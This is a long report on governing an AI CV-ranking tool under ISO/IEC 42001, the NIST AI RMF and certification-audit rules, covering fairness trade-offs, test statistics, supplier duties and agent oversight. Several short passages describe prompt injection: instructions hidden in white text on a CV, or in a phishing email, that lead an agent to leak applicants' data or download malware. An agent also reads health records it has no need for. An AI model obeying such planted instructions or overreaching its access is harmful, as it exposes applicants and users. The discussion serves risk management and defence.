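The two groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of applicants who are qualified: 50% in Group A and 30% in Group B. A group's selection rate depends on its base rate in a simple way:

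selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If the true and false positive rates are the same for both groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, the 12 points in the table. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool shortlists qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, in which case it doesn't help identify qualified people. A better tool makes the gap wider, and one that made no mistakes would shortlist 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B, a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 0.6.

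Precision causes a similar conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed that the error rates, precision and base rate of any group are tied together:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

If the firm raised precision for Group B to 80%, to match Group A, and kept the true positive rate at 80%, two other measures would get worse. The formula gives a false positive rate of 8.6%, so the tool could shortlist only 30 unqualified people from Group B instead of 70. Unqualified applicants from Group A would then be more than twice as likely to get an interview as those from Group B. The selection rate for Group B would fall to 30%, and the four-fifths ratio to 0.6.

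*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves a related result for tools that give scores. It considers three conditions, the first of which is that scores are calibrated in each group, so about 70% of the people who score 70% are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

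A supplier could use these proofs as an excuse, but they leave more room than the word "impossible" suggests. If the tool shortlisted ten more people from Group B, the selection rate would reach 40% and the ratio would be exactly 0.8. Even if all ten were unqualified, the false positive rate would rise only from 20% to 22.9%. With a tolerance of three points, the tool would then pass both equalised odds and the four-fifths rule. (An employer that never interviewed those ten would have improved the statistics and nothing else.)

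The proofs also take the base rates as given. In hiring, those rates depend on someone's judgement of who is qualified, and TS 12791 calls for organisations to consider the possible unintended effects of labels that stand in for something unobservable. Suppose the recruiters had wrongly marked 50 good applicants from Group B as unqualified, and the tool, having learned from similar judgements, rejected all 50. The tool would then have shortlisted 120 of the 200 Group B applicants who were actually qualified. Group B's true positive rate would be 60%, 20 points below Group A's, so the firm would have breached its own limit and the test report would not show it.

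So a firm that relies on equalised odds has to defend its labels as well as its tool. It could have two recruiters judge each CV without seeing the name, then report how often they agree. ISO/IEC TS 4213 suggests this check for establishing the correct answers. Frequent disagreement would show that the base rates are unreliable, but agreement wouldn't prove the labels correct, since both recruiters could share a prejudice.

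### What 300 clean tests show

The firm also worries that its tool might credit an applicant with a degree she never earned. It runs 300 CVs through the tool, checks every summary and finds no invented qualifications. The sales team wants to say that the tool doesn't invent qualifications.

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The firm can find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with its result by solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.99%. It can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by n after n tests without a failure.

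A 1% failure rate may be too high, since it would mean 1,000 false summaries a year if employers ran 100,000 CVs through the tool. To support a rate below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the firm made its 300 CVs by changing the names and dates on 30 originals, it has closer to 30 independent tests, and the limit is nearer 10%. A customer can't see this in a report that gives only the number of tests, so they should ask where the CVs came from.

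The other assumption is that the tests are a random sample of the cases the tool will handle in use. Suppose all 300 CVs had a plain, single-column layout, but a fifth of real applicants send two-column CVs, and the tool misreads 10% of those. Even if it never fails on plain CVs, its failure rate in use is 2%, twice the supposed limit. The 1% limit was correct for plain CVs, but testing more of them would only have made the firm more confident in a figure that was wrong for applicants as a whole.

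Use can drift away from the tests in less visible ways, and ISO/IEC TR 24027 states that "a system that passes an audit can drift out of conformity". In an ISO/IEC example, a speech recogniser is intended for equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of the speakers turn out to be men, its overall performance can change even though neither the software nor any speaker has changed. The model company may also replace the language model, and the 300 results would then describe the earlier product. An applicant who hides an instruction in white text can't be treated as a random draw, because she has looked for an input that makes the tool fail.

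The draft of 24029-3 deals with this by requiring organisations to regularly collect data from real use and retest against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. For the firm, that could mean drawing 300 CVs at random from last month's applications, with its customers' permission. The firm would also need a rule for what to do when results on the new sample miss a threshold.

Sampling error affects the fairness result too. With 250 qualified applicants in one group and 150 in the other, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of about eight points in either direction. A measured gap of five points, well within the firm's ten-point limit, is compatible with a true gap of more than 13. The firm should decide in advance whether the limit applies to the measured gap or to the upper end of the range of compatible true gaps. Using the upper end is stricter and gives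 the firm a reason to test more people. TS 4213 includes statistical tests for comparing groups and corrections for making many comparisons at once. The corrections matter because a firm that compares 20 groups will probably find one alarming gap by chance.

### Who should set the pass mark

NIST leaves risk tolerance to operators because acceptable risk depends on the context. Similarly, ISO/IEC TS 4213 makes the choice of metric depend on "the use case and domain constraints", and Raza and colleagues let evaluators set the weights in their evaluation framework. The hiring example supports this approach. An employer that needs 300 warehouse workers by Christmas can tolerate unqualified people on its shortlist, while a hospital looking for one surgeon would rather miss a good applicant than interview 20 bad ones.

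The technology also changes faster than committees can update standards. A pass mark for reading misspelt CVs that was hard for language models to reach in 2021 would be easy for today's models, so almost any system could be certified against a standard that contained it. The standards also have to serve every sector. ISO/IEC describe the techniques in TS 12791 as "agnostic of context", and their examples include a credit-rating system and an online chess game.

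Critics say this freedom makes real systems hard to certify. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) write in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that, without suitable standards, certification bodies "lack objective criteria for evaluation". Di Scala and colleagues warn that assessing whether a system complies "proves elusive" without a common language like the one they propose. Neither group proposes a particular pass mark.

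The freedom also lets firms judge their own tools against rules they set themselves. Two suppliers of ranking tools could both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates while one limits the gap in true positive rates to ten points and the other requires a selection ratio of at least 0.8. The tool in the example would pass at the first company and fail at the second. An employer comparing the two certificates would see no difference, even though the supplier with the stricter rule would have delayed releases to meet it.

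TS 12791 limits the freedom that delegation gives operators by requiring written reasons and a tolerance set before the evaluation. This makes it harder for a firm to move the limit afterwards, but a firm can still choose a lax limit early and write a plausible justification for it.

They can also reply that firms can easily game a fixed number, as the ten extra applicants from Group B show. This is a good argument against relying on one number, but a weaker one for letting each firm choose its own, since a firm that would game a public threshold can more easily set a private one that it already meets. TS 12791 suggests using several metrics together, broken down by group, partly to avoid gaming, and a sector body could require that just as well as a firm could.

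The argument from changing technology is stronger for some measures than for others. Robustness to typing errors depends on how a system reads text, so its pass mark will become outdated. A selection ratio describes what happens to people, so anyone can still apply the four-fifths rule, which predates language models by decades, to a written exam, a panel of interviewers or the firm's tool.

Under the rule, everybody in US hiring can calculate the same figure and knows what 0.8 means. But the figure ignores qualifications, so in the example a tool that made no mistakes would score 0.6 and look worse than the flawed tool, which scores 0.76. A threshold like this works best as a trigger for an explanation. A firm that scores below 0.8 has to explain why, and it might point to equal true positive rates, with evidence that its labels are sound. A committee for hiring tools could add a second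 trigger for true positive rates and set a minimum number of applicants for each test.

Another option is to publish detailed criteria and let firms apply them. Autischer and colleagues tried this with the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire on six dimensions of trustworthiness, which the assessor answers with evidence about the system. They used it to assess facial-expression software that an art installation relied on to change the course of a film as people watched. Their baseline model lacked the data on race and age needed to assess fairness. They adapted the datasets and improved the model, and when they reassessed it, it met the criteria for reliability and fairness. Testing also revealed reliability problems that a document review alone could have missed.

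The experiment suggests that published criteria can improve a system, at least when its developers want to improve it, but it can't show how a reluctant firm would behave. The same team rebuilt the model, chose the two dimensions to examine and marked the result. For lack of time, it left out other dimensions that carried a similar risk. Autischer and colleagues treat the catalogue as preparation for formal compliance, not a substitute for it.

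Raza and colleagues go further and publish numerical limits. They void a benchmark, for instance, if its contamination score reaches 0.40, meaning that too much of the test material may have leaked into the model's training data. TS 4213 is stricter because it allows no overlap at all, but a firm that buys access to a language model usually can't see the training data and so can't verify that there is none. A looser limit that can be measured may therefore be more useful. Raza and colleagues also mark a dimension "not applicable" when no suitable test exists, so the gap in the evidence stays visible and doesn't count as a pass or a fail.

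The least burdensome reform would let operators keep choosing their measures and pass marks but require them to publish those choices. New York City's bias audits already make selection figures for some hiring tools public. Each firm would state its measure, its limit, the date it set the limit, the number of applicants tested and the result. Context may justify one supplier in choosing a limit of ten points where a competitor chose five, but it doesn't justify either in withholding the figure from employers and applicants. Some firms would object that publication exposes them to lawsuits, and they may be right. The firms with the most lenient limits would have the most to fear, and customers currently cannot tell which firms those are.

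## Dividing duties between model developers and deployers

The firm can set a strict pass mark for its tool but has limited influence over whether the tool meets it, because another company trained the language model that reads the CVs. Employers then decide how to use the rankings. Under ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, the firm should manage risks that start with the model developer or appear only when an employer uses the tool, and its main way to influence either company is through a contract.

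### Roles in the supply chain

To divide the duties, the firm first has to settle its roles, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists six kinds of role and refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989 for detailed descriptions:

- **AI providers** supply platforms, products or services. The model company provides a platform, and the firm provides a product.
- **AI producers** design, develop, test or deploy AI systems. Both companies do this.
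- **AI customers** include the users of a system. The employers are the firm's customers, and the firm is a customer of the model company.
- **AI partners** include system integrators and suppliers of data, such as a contractor who connects the tool to an employer's HR software.
- **AI subjects** include the people whose data a system processes. Here they are the applicants.
- **Relevant authorities** include regulators and policymakers.

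The firm is therefore a producer, a provider and a customer at once. These roles can determine which requirements and controls apply to it, and to what extent.

ISO/IEC 42001 lists "AI deployers" among the producers, along with developers and testers, but many people would call the employer the deployer. If a contract gives duties to "the deployer" without defining the word, the firm and the employer may each think the other is responsible for them.

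Processing personal data creates another pair of roles. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The firm is probably a processor when it ranks applicants for an employer, but it may become a controller if it keeps the applicants' CVs to improve its tool.

### Supplier and customer controls

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
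|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for what? | A.10.2: allocate responsibilities among the organisation, partners, suppliers, customers and third parties | GOVERN 6.1: have policies for risks associated with third parties, including infringement of their rights |
| Is a bought component acceptable? | A.10.3: have a process that keeps the use of suppliers' products in line with the organisation's own approach | MAP 4.1 and 4.2: map the risks of components and document the controls on them |
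| Does it stay acceptable? | Clause 8.1: ensure control of relevant external products and services | MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2: monitor third-party resources and pre-trained models |
| What happens if it fails? | Guidance to A.10.3: require the supplier to take corrective action | GOVERN 6.2: have contingency processes for high-risk third-party data and systems |
| What do customers need? | A.10.4: consider their expectations and needs | MANAGE 1.4: document the remaining risks to buyers and end users |

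The wording in the right-hand column condenses NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

Control A.10.2 requires the parties to divide their responsibilities but doesn't specify how. Its objective is that the organisation remains accountable and that risks are "appropriately apportioned". A contract that made employers responsible for every error in the ranking would arguably satisfy the control without meeting its objective.

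NIST publishes a crosswalk that matches its subcategories to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs GOVERN 6.2, on contingency processes, with the guidance on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers, but neither mentions a contingency plan in the published standard. A firm that relied on the crosswalk could therefore mark GOVERN 6.2 as met without having a plan for a failure of the model developer's service.

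Under the supplier guidance, the firm should require the model company to correct a model that doesn't perform as intended or that harms people. But this also depends on the model company's cooperation, because the firm's management system creates no duties for that company.

### What each party has to do

The firm can begin with the model company's documents. Under ISO/IEC 42001's guidance, technical documentation can cover a system's intended purpose, instructions, error rates, limitations and test records. From these, the firm might learn whether the model company permits use in hiring and which languages it tested. It is unlikely to learn how the model treats a career break. Even a candid model company may not know, since, according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), developers often have no information about how others may use their systems. (An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by the model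 company would not answer the question either.)

The firm therefore has to test the finished product, which combines the model with the firm's own instructions, its scoring and the software that extracts text from CVs. It could submit 200 CVs twice, once with a two-year career break and once without. If the break lowers applicants' ranking by 15 places on average, the firm has found a problem without seeing inside the model. It could then run the same pairs through a competing model. If the drop disappears, the first model is the likely source, and if it persists, the firm should look at its own instructions.

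Next, the firm has to tell employers what it found. The guidance on user information covers the system's purpose and accuracy, when and how to override it, what human oversight it needs, and any updates. The firm should also state the limits of its evidence. For example, it might have test results for English CVs for shop and office jobs but none for surgeons.

ISO/IEC 42001's guidance allows an organisation to treat a risk by informing its customer, "so that the customer can then treat the corresponding risks". This works only if the customer can act on the information. For example, if the developer of a CV-screening tool warns recruiters that it misreads two-column CVs, the warning helps those who can see which applicants sent one. Recruiters who see only a ranked list of names can't use the warning, so the applicants are no better off even though the developer's register lists the risk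 as treated.

Employers have to supervise the tool in use. The guidance covers reviewers with authority to override the tool, monitoring of its accuracy, and logs that show whether staff use it as intended. An employer that follows the instructions and still has concerns about the effect on applicants should tell its supplier. None of this binds an employer that doesn't apply the standard, so the supplier needs to put these duties in the contract. The EU's AI Act also places duties on deployers.

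An employer can easily promise human oversight of a hiring tool, but providing it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose an employer has 3,000 applicants and two recruiters, and the tool puts 2,900 applicants below the interview line. At two minutes each, reading those 2,900 CVs would take almost 97 hours, which is the work the employer bought the tool to avoid. Reading a random 60 would take two hours. If the tool has wrongly placed 5% of the 2,900 below the line, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those mistakes. The recruiters would then know the tool had made errors, but most of the 145 people affected would remain below the line unless the employer paused the process and read more CVs.

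The firm could document the division like this:

| Duty | Holder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the model's intended uses and limitations | Model company | Technical documentation for a named version |
| Give notice of changes to the model | Model company, if the contract requires it | Dated notices |
| Test the product for unfair ranking and invented qualifications | Firm | Reports that give the model version, test data and date |
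| Explain the limits of use | Firm | User information; each employer's acknowledgement |
| Repeat the tests after a change | Firm | Results from before and after |
| Give recruiters time and authority to overrule the tool | Employer | Hours allotted; log of overrides |
| Monitor results for its own vacancies | Employer | Shortlisting rates by group; sample checks |
| Receive and answer applicants' complaints | Employer and firm | Log of complaints, replies and corrections |
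| Investigate faults | Firm, with the model company where necessary | Fault reports; record of corrective action |

If the override log contains no overrides across 10,000 rankings, recruiters may have found the tool excellent, but they have more likely stopped checking its rankings.

### Managing a model from outside

The employer is closest to the applicants but knows least about why the tool ranks them as it does. It cannot inspect the tool, and the firm cannot inspect the model. NIST acknowledges that a developer's risk metrics may not match those of the organisation that deploys the system, and that the developer may not be open about them. It also notes that people in charge of one part of the life cycle often lack "full visibility or control" over the others. NIST still expects every party to manage the risks of whatever it develops, deploys or uses.

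This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the firm has the CVs and the recruiters' judgements and is therefore better placed than the model company to test a ranking. The test with paired CVs shows that the firm can measure an unfair effect without knowing the cause. The cause matters more when the firm tries to fix the fault. It could hide dates from the model to conceal career breaks, but then the model could no longer distinguish two years of experience from twenty.

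Changes to the model make this harder. Suppose women's shortlisting rate drops one week, although the firm has not changed its software. The applicants may be different that week, an employer may have reworded its vacancies, or the model company may have updated the model. The firm can check the first two explanations against its records, but it needs the model company to confirm the third.

Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to review the consequences of unintended changes and mitigate any adverse effects as necessary, but the organisation must first notice the change. The clause also requires organisations to control external services. The standard defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, so a contract term or a monthly test can qualify. According to a note to the definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

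### Remedies and their limits

A good contract would give the firm 60 days' notice of any change, access to the old version during that time, and help with investigating faults. A bank might get such terms, but a firm of this size would probably have to accept the standard ones, as the small consultancy StackAware did with OpenAI. If the model company breaks the contract, any compensation goes to the firm, not to the applicants.

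Documentation costs the model company less than special terms, but the company decides what to disclose, and a model update can make the documentation out of date. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely deployed agents, AI systems that take actions by themselves, and found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. Transparency varied substantially between developers, so a buyer can at least favour the more open ones.

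A firm that is notified of a change knows when to test, but it may not know what to test for. The model company may also consider a change too small to announce. For example, an adjustment to how the model reads long documents might cause serious problems for a firm whose applicants send eight-page CVs, even if it hardly affects most customers.

Repeat testing is the best remedy for a small firm because it needs no help from the supplier. Suppose an update makes the model misread 2% of CVs. Checking 50 randomly chosen CVs has a 64% chance of catching at least one error, and checking 150 raises that to 95%. If employers run 100,000 CVs through the tool each year and the firm checks it weekly, the tool could still process up to about 1,900 CVs, and misread about 38 of them, before the firm can discover the change.

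The firm should test the tool each week on the same set of CVs, to compare results over time, and on a fresh random sample, because the fixed set may lack a layout that confuses the new model. If the firm adjusts the tool's instructions until it passes on the fixed set, it needs new test data.

Testing also has little value if the firm cannot act on a bad result. A contingency plan under GOVERN 6.2 could name a second model that the firm has already tested, or let employers switch off the ranking and read CVs in order of arrival. Having a second model ready roughly doubles the testing, and the second model may have different faults.

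### When the system acts by itself

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) distinguishes agents from systems that only generate content. Agents connect to other software and can plan and act without human intervention. A hiring agent built by the firm might reject some applicants, email the others and book interviews. A recruiter using the ranking tool has a chance to spot an error before acting on it, but an agent could send 500 mistaken rejections overnight.

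Agents also have the weaknesses of the language models inside them. In one of the guidance's examples, attackers hide instructions in a phishing email to make an email-monitoring agent download malware. Someone could similarly hide instructions in white text on a CV to make a hiring agent forward the other applicants' details. The hiring agent would probably also rely on calendar and email services from other suppliers, so the firm would have more parties on the list it keeps under A.10.2.

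ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention agents. The closest it comes is the level of automation, which Annex C lists as a source of risk and Annex B as a possible reason for an impact assessment. Dhiman sees a "widening gap" between general-purpose and agentic AI on one side and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act on the other. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) says these documents prescribe no unified model for governing an agent's growing autonomy while it runs. According to *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), NIST's Generative AI Profile still leaves organisations to design their own register of agents, limits on running agents and process for withdrawing access.

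Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written two profiles that address parts of the problem. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covers the kind of model that the firm buys. Because a general-purpose model has no single use, the firm would still need its own tests for hiring.

The second profile, from February 2026, extends the AI RMF to agents and is much more specific than A.10.2 about who does what. As PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes it, model developers build defences for safe planning and tool use, and vendors disclose workflow risks and assess security. Business buyers put safeguards for agents in procurement contracts and require suppliers to disclose the level of autonomy. End users set clear objectives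 and review requests for approval. The profile grades autonomy from L0, direct human control, to L5, where people only observe. At L4 and L5 it calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and role-based permissions.

This helps an employer ask a supplier better questions, but according to the profile, many techniques for measuring the risks remain underdeveloped. Agents may also work too quickly for people to review their actions. According to PPC Land, managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI, which is a problem for a firm that already struggles to test one model.

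The Australian centre wrote its guidance with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The agencies recommend a verified identity for each agent, credentials that expire quickly, and human approval for high-impact actions. CyberScoop notes that they leave the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions are high-impact. The firm would therefore decide whether a rejection is "high-impact", and an employer that rejects 2,900 people at a time may regard one rejection as routine even though the applicant probably would not.

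NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a project to adapt its catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including single agents, groups of agents and assistants built on language models. NIST renamed the project in October 2026. The project page, last updated on 20 October, has a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. The overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they could help the firm defend against instructions hidden in a CV, but not against an agent that follows its instructions and rejects too many women.

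*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that a risk framework for agents should set explicit limits on their autonomy and assess the whole sequence of plans, tools and actions, not just the final output. For example, an agent might book all the right interviews after opening health records it had no reason to read. A test that checked only the bookings would miss this, so tests will have to examine the agent's steps as well.

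For now the firm has to set most of these limits itself. It could let the agent book interviews, restrict it to the hiring inbox, and require a recruiter's approval for each rejection. It would also have to design the approval screen carefully, because a recruiter who can approve 500 rejections with one click is unlikely to read each CV first.

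## How a certification audit is carried out

A certification audit checks whether an AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 and whether the people running it do what their own documents require. The auditors must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the requirements of both. A certification body that wants accreditation in India must use the checklist to show where its procedures meet each requirement.

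Other countries use the same rules. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* page lists ISO/IEC 42006 for a US accreditation programme. Japan adopted the standard without technical changes in August 2026, according to the preface of the Japanese Standards Association's *AI マネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項* (2026). Public comment on a European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), closed on 10 October.

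### Before the auditors arrive

The firm with the ranking tool has to audit itself first. According to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification body's guide for its clients, the auditors will confirm that at least one internal audit and one management review have covered the scope. A firm therefore can't buy a set of templates and pass within days. It also has no reason to hide problems its internal auditor found. A record showing that the firm released a version without a bias test in March and had fixed the cause by May is better evidence of a working system than three clean reports.

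In its application, the firm describes the scope it wants, its sites and staff, and any outsourced processes that affect conformity, which should include the language model it bought. It also has to disclose whether a consultant helped build the management system and, if so, who. The certification body can decline the application, but it has to document and explain its reasons.

The question about consultants is meant to prevent people from auditing their own advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from offering management-system consultancy and from carrying out internal audits for the clients they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars them from advising those clients on management systems for information security, data protection or risk management, so a certification body can't serve as a firm's external data protection officer and then certify it. The ban on internal audits still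 applies if the audit is called an "inspection". Anyone who has personally advised the firm should wait at least two years before auditing it. Auditors may teach public courses if they give only generic information, and they may point out where a client could improve, but they may not recommend a specific solution.

Under these rules, the firm still chooses and pays the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists finances among the possible threats to impartiality and requires certification bodies to show that commercial pressure does not compromise their work.

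The certification body then has to settle the scope. ISOQAR advises clients to state their AI role in the scope and refer to the statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". If the scope covers the ranking tool, the firm can't leave out the team that prepares the tool's test data. Read literally, however, the rule doesn't cover a tool that the firm has left out of the scope.

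If services lie partly outside the scope, the firm has to address its interfaces with them and include them in its risk assessment. If the assessment has no entry for the bought language model, the auditor has a clear reason to object.

### Who the auditors are

Each auditor needs education or training equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection. At least one year of experience must relate to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems, and they must have completed at least ten audit days, or three complete management-system audits, in the past five years. These can be audits of quality or information security, so a newly qualified auditor may never have audited an AI management system.

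Audit team leaders normally need to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Hardly anyone could have met that condition at first, so ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, accepts three information-security audits instead until the end of 2027. Until then, the person leading a firm's audit may know far more about information security than about AI problems such as biased rankings.

The audit team must collectively understand risk assessment, impact assessment, data quality and bias, including the fairness metrics in ISO/IEC TR 24027, though no single member has to know all of this. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to affected people back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if applicants over 60 complained about their rankings, the team might trace the problem to a data requirement that didn't specify enough CVs from older people.

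An auditor with one year of AI experience is not well prepared to judge whether recruiters' labels are sound enough to support a claim of equal error rates. The certification body can add a technical expert, who may advise the auditors but not act as an auditor. It must also define what its auditors need to know about the client's field. Accreditation may be weak evidence of that knowledge, because NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) do not divide the programme into sectors. The firm learns the auditors' names in advance, can request information about their backgrounds and may object to any of them. A careful employer could ask the firm for the same information.

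### How long the audit takes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets a starting figure for audit time, and NABCB requires certification bodies to use it. The figure depends on the organisation's role and how many people take part in the AI life cycle. JSA's *ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*, the draft of the Japanese edition, contains the full table of figures. Sensiba publishes part of the table in English, with the same figures for an organisation of the firm's size. An auditor day is eight hours.

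| Role, with 46 to 65 people | Initial audit | Surveillance per year (about a third) | Renewal (at least two-thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or provider | 7 days | 2.3 days | 4.7 days |
| User | 7 days | 2.3 days | 4.7 days |
| Producer | 10 days | 3.3 days | 6.7 days |
| Several roles | 13 days | 4.3 days | 8.7 days |

The firm belongs in the last row because it has several roles. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a producer more narrowly, as one that designs and trains AI models, but even under that description the firm would still be both a provider and a customer. The firm would save six days if it called itself only a provider, so the certification body should compare the roles in the application with the firm's contracts.

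Sources also differ on whom to include in the headcount. JSA includes contract staff under the organisation's control, converts part-timers to full-time equivalents and excludes external service providers, whereas Sensiba advises organisations to count third-party vendors.

The certification body adjusts the starting figure for the number of AI systems, legal frameworks, supplier contracts and controls, and for high-risk or sensitive uses. Annex B offers two methods, which give different results for the same firm. Suppose the firm sells its tool in the United Kingdom and the European Union. The first method adds a day for the second legal framework and between half a day and two days for a high-risk system, for a total of 14.5 to 16 days. The second scores the organisation's business and its AI systems separately, then applies a percentage. The firm would probably fall in the middle band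 on both scales, so the adjustment would be zero and the audit would take 13 days, even though the tool is high-risk and depends entirely on another company's model. NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, also scores such factors and applies percentages.

The worked examples for the first method are less strict than the method's table. In one, a company with 10,500 employees in Australia and Spain uses an AI system to track everyone's working hours and efficiency. Only 427 employees take part in the AI life cycle, so the starting figure for a user is 11 days, and the second legal framework adds one day. The example describes the system as affecting employees' rights but adds no time for this.

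Audit time therefore depends much more on how many people run a system than on how many it affects. If ten people could build and support the same ranking tool, the starting figure would fall from 13 days to 6.5, even though the tool would affect just as many applicants.

Planning and reporting can take up to about 30% of the 13 days, which leaves around nine for examining the firm on site or in remote sessions. If stage 1 uses two of them, the auditors have seven days, or 56 hours, for stage 2. That is less than an hour and a half for each of the 38 controls, even if they spend no time on the main clauses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives a range of three to nine days or more for stage 2.

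Some rules protect audit time. The certification body must schedule extra time to evaluate corrective actions, so a hurried auditor has one less reason to overlook a problem. Two auditors who spend a day together with the same person normally count as one auditor day, according to European Accreditation's *Question 50.3 ISO/IEC 17021-1 cl. 9.1.4* (2025).

### Access to source code and data

Before the audit, the certification body must ask the firm whether any material is too confidential or sensitive to show. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, it must tell the firm that the audit will not take place until the firm arranges access. The two sides also agree on safeguards for trade secrets and personal information.

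The firm can show its own code and test reports. Applicants' CVs are harder to show because they contain personal data that employers supplied, but an auditor could look at a few on the firm's screens without taking copies. The firm has no access to the model company's code or training data. A certification body would probably accept that, because it is auditing how the firm manages a model it bought, not how the model company built it.

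The auditors should be less accommodating if the firm offers only a slide summarising its bias tests, because they can't verify that the tool stayed within the firm's ten-point limit without seeing the results. They have no right to seize evidence, but they can refuse to go ahead, and a firm that has promised a customer a certificate by December will take that seriously.

### Stage 1: the documents

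In stage 1 the auditors study the design of the management system. They read the policy, the risk and impact assessments, the treatment plan and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the firm is ready for the rest of the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* estimates that this stage takes one to two days, and LRQA usually allows two days.

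The stage 1 report lists anything that could become a nonconformity in stage 2. For example, the impact assessment might identify a risk that the tool could disadvantage people with career breaks, while the risk assessment omits them. The firm can resolve this inconsistency before stage 2. If the problems are serious, the certification body can postpone or cancel stage 2. If the firm changes its system significantly between the two stages, the auditors may have to repeat some or all of stage 1.

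Although a firm can rewrite a document between the two stages, it can't go back and run a test that was due before a release in June.

### Stage 2: the practice

In stage 2, the auditors evaluate whether the management system works in practice and "confirm that the client adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes the client's own processes and documents among the audit criteria, alongside the standard for which the client seeks certification. If a firm writes a release procedure, for example, auditors can therefore check whether it follows that procedure.

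The auditors gather evidence by interviewing people, observing work, and reviewing documents and records. They might ask an engineer to say who can approve a release, watch a support worker handle an applicant's complaint, and request the bias reports for four of the year's 12 releases. They should choose the four releases themselves.

Sampling is much better at finding repeated failures than single lapses. If the firm skipped the bias test for one release out of 12, a random sample of four releases has a one-in-three chance of including that release. If the firm skipped the test for six releases, the chance of catching at least one is 97%. The auditors have to tell the firm at the closing meeting that their evidence comes from a sample, and the audit report has to include a disclaimer saying so. LRQA also warns clients that the lack of findings in an area does not prove that the area has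 no problems.

Neither standard requires auditors to run their own test of the model or the product. ISO/IEC 42006 refers to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for how to conduct an audit and adds nothing about AI. A marked-up final draft, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), shows that an earlier version's contents list included a subclause called "Specific elements of the AIMS [AI management system] audit". ISO/IEC published the standard without that subclause.

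Certification bodies can still do more than the minimum. LRQA describes "functional testing" of controls on a representative sample. At the firm, an auditor might ask an engineer to try releasing an update without a bias report to see whether the software blocks it, which would test the control but not the ranking. An auditor could also watch a data scientist repeat the June bias test and compare the result with the figure on file. Any difference would need an explanation. Even if the figures matched, the auditor would have learned nothing about applicants outside the firm's own test set.

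The Standards Council of Canada ran a pilot that combined audits of management systems with reviews of individual AI products and services. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reports one of its lessons: ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general", and in higher-risk settings certifiers should combine it with a sector scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules. Food safety already has such schemes. A scheme for hiring tools could set the share of releases that an auditor must check.

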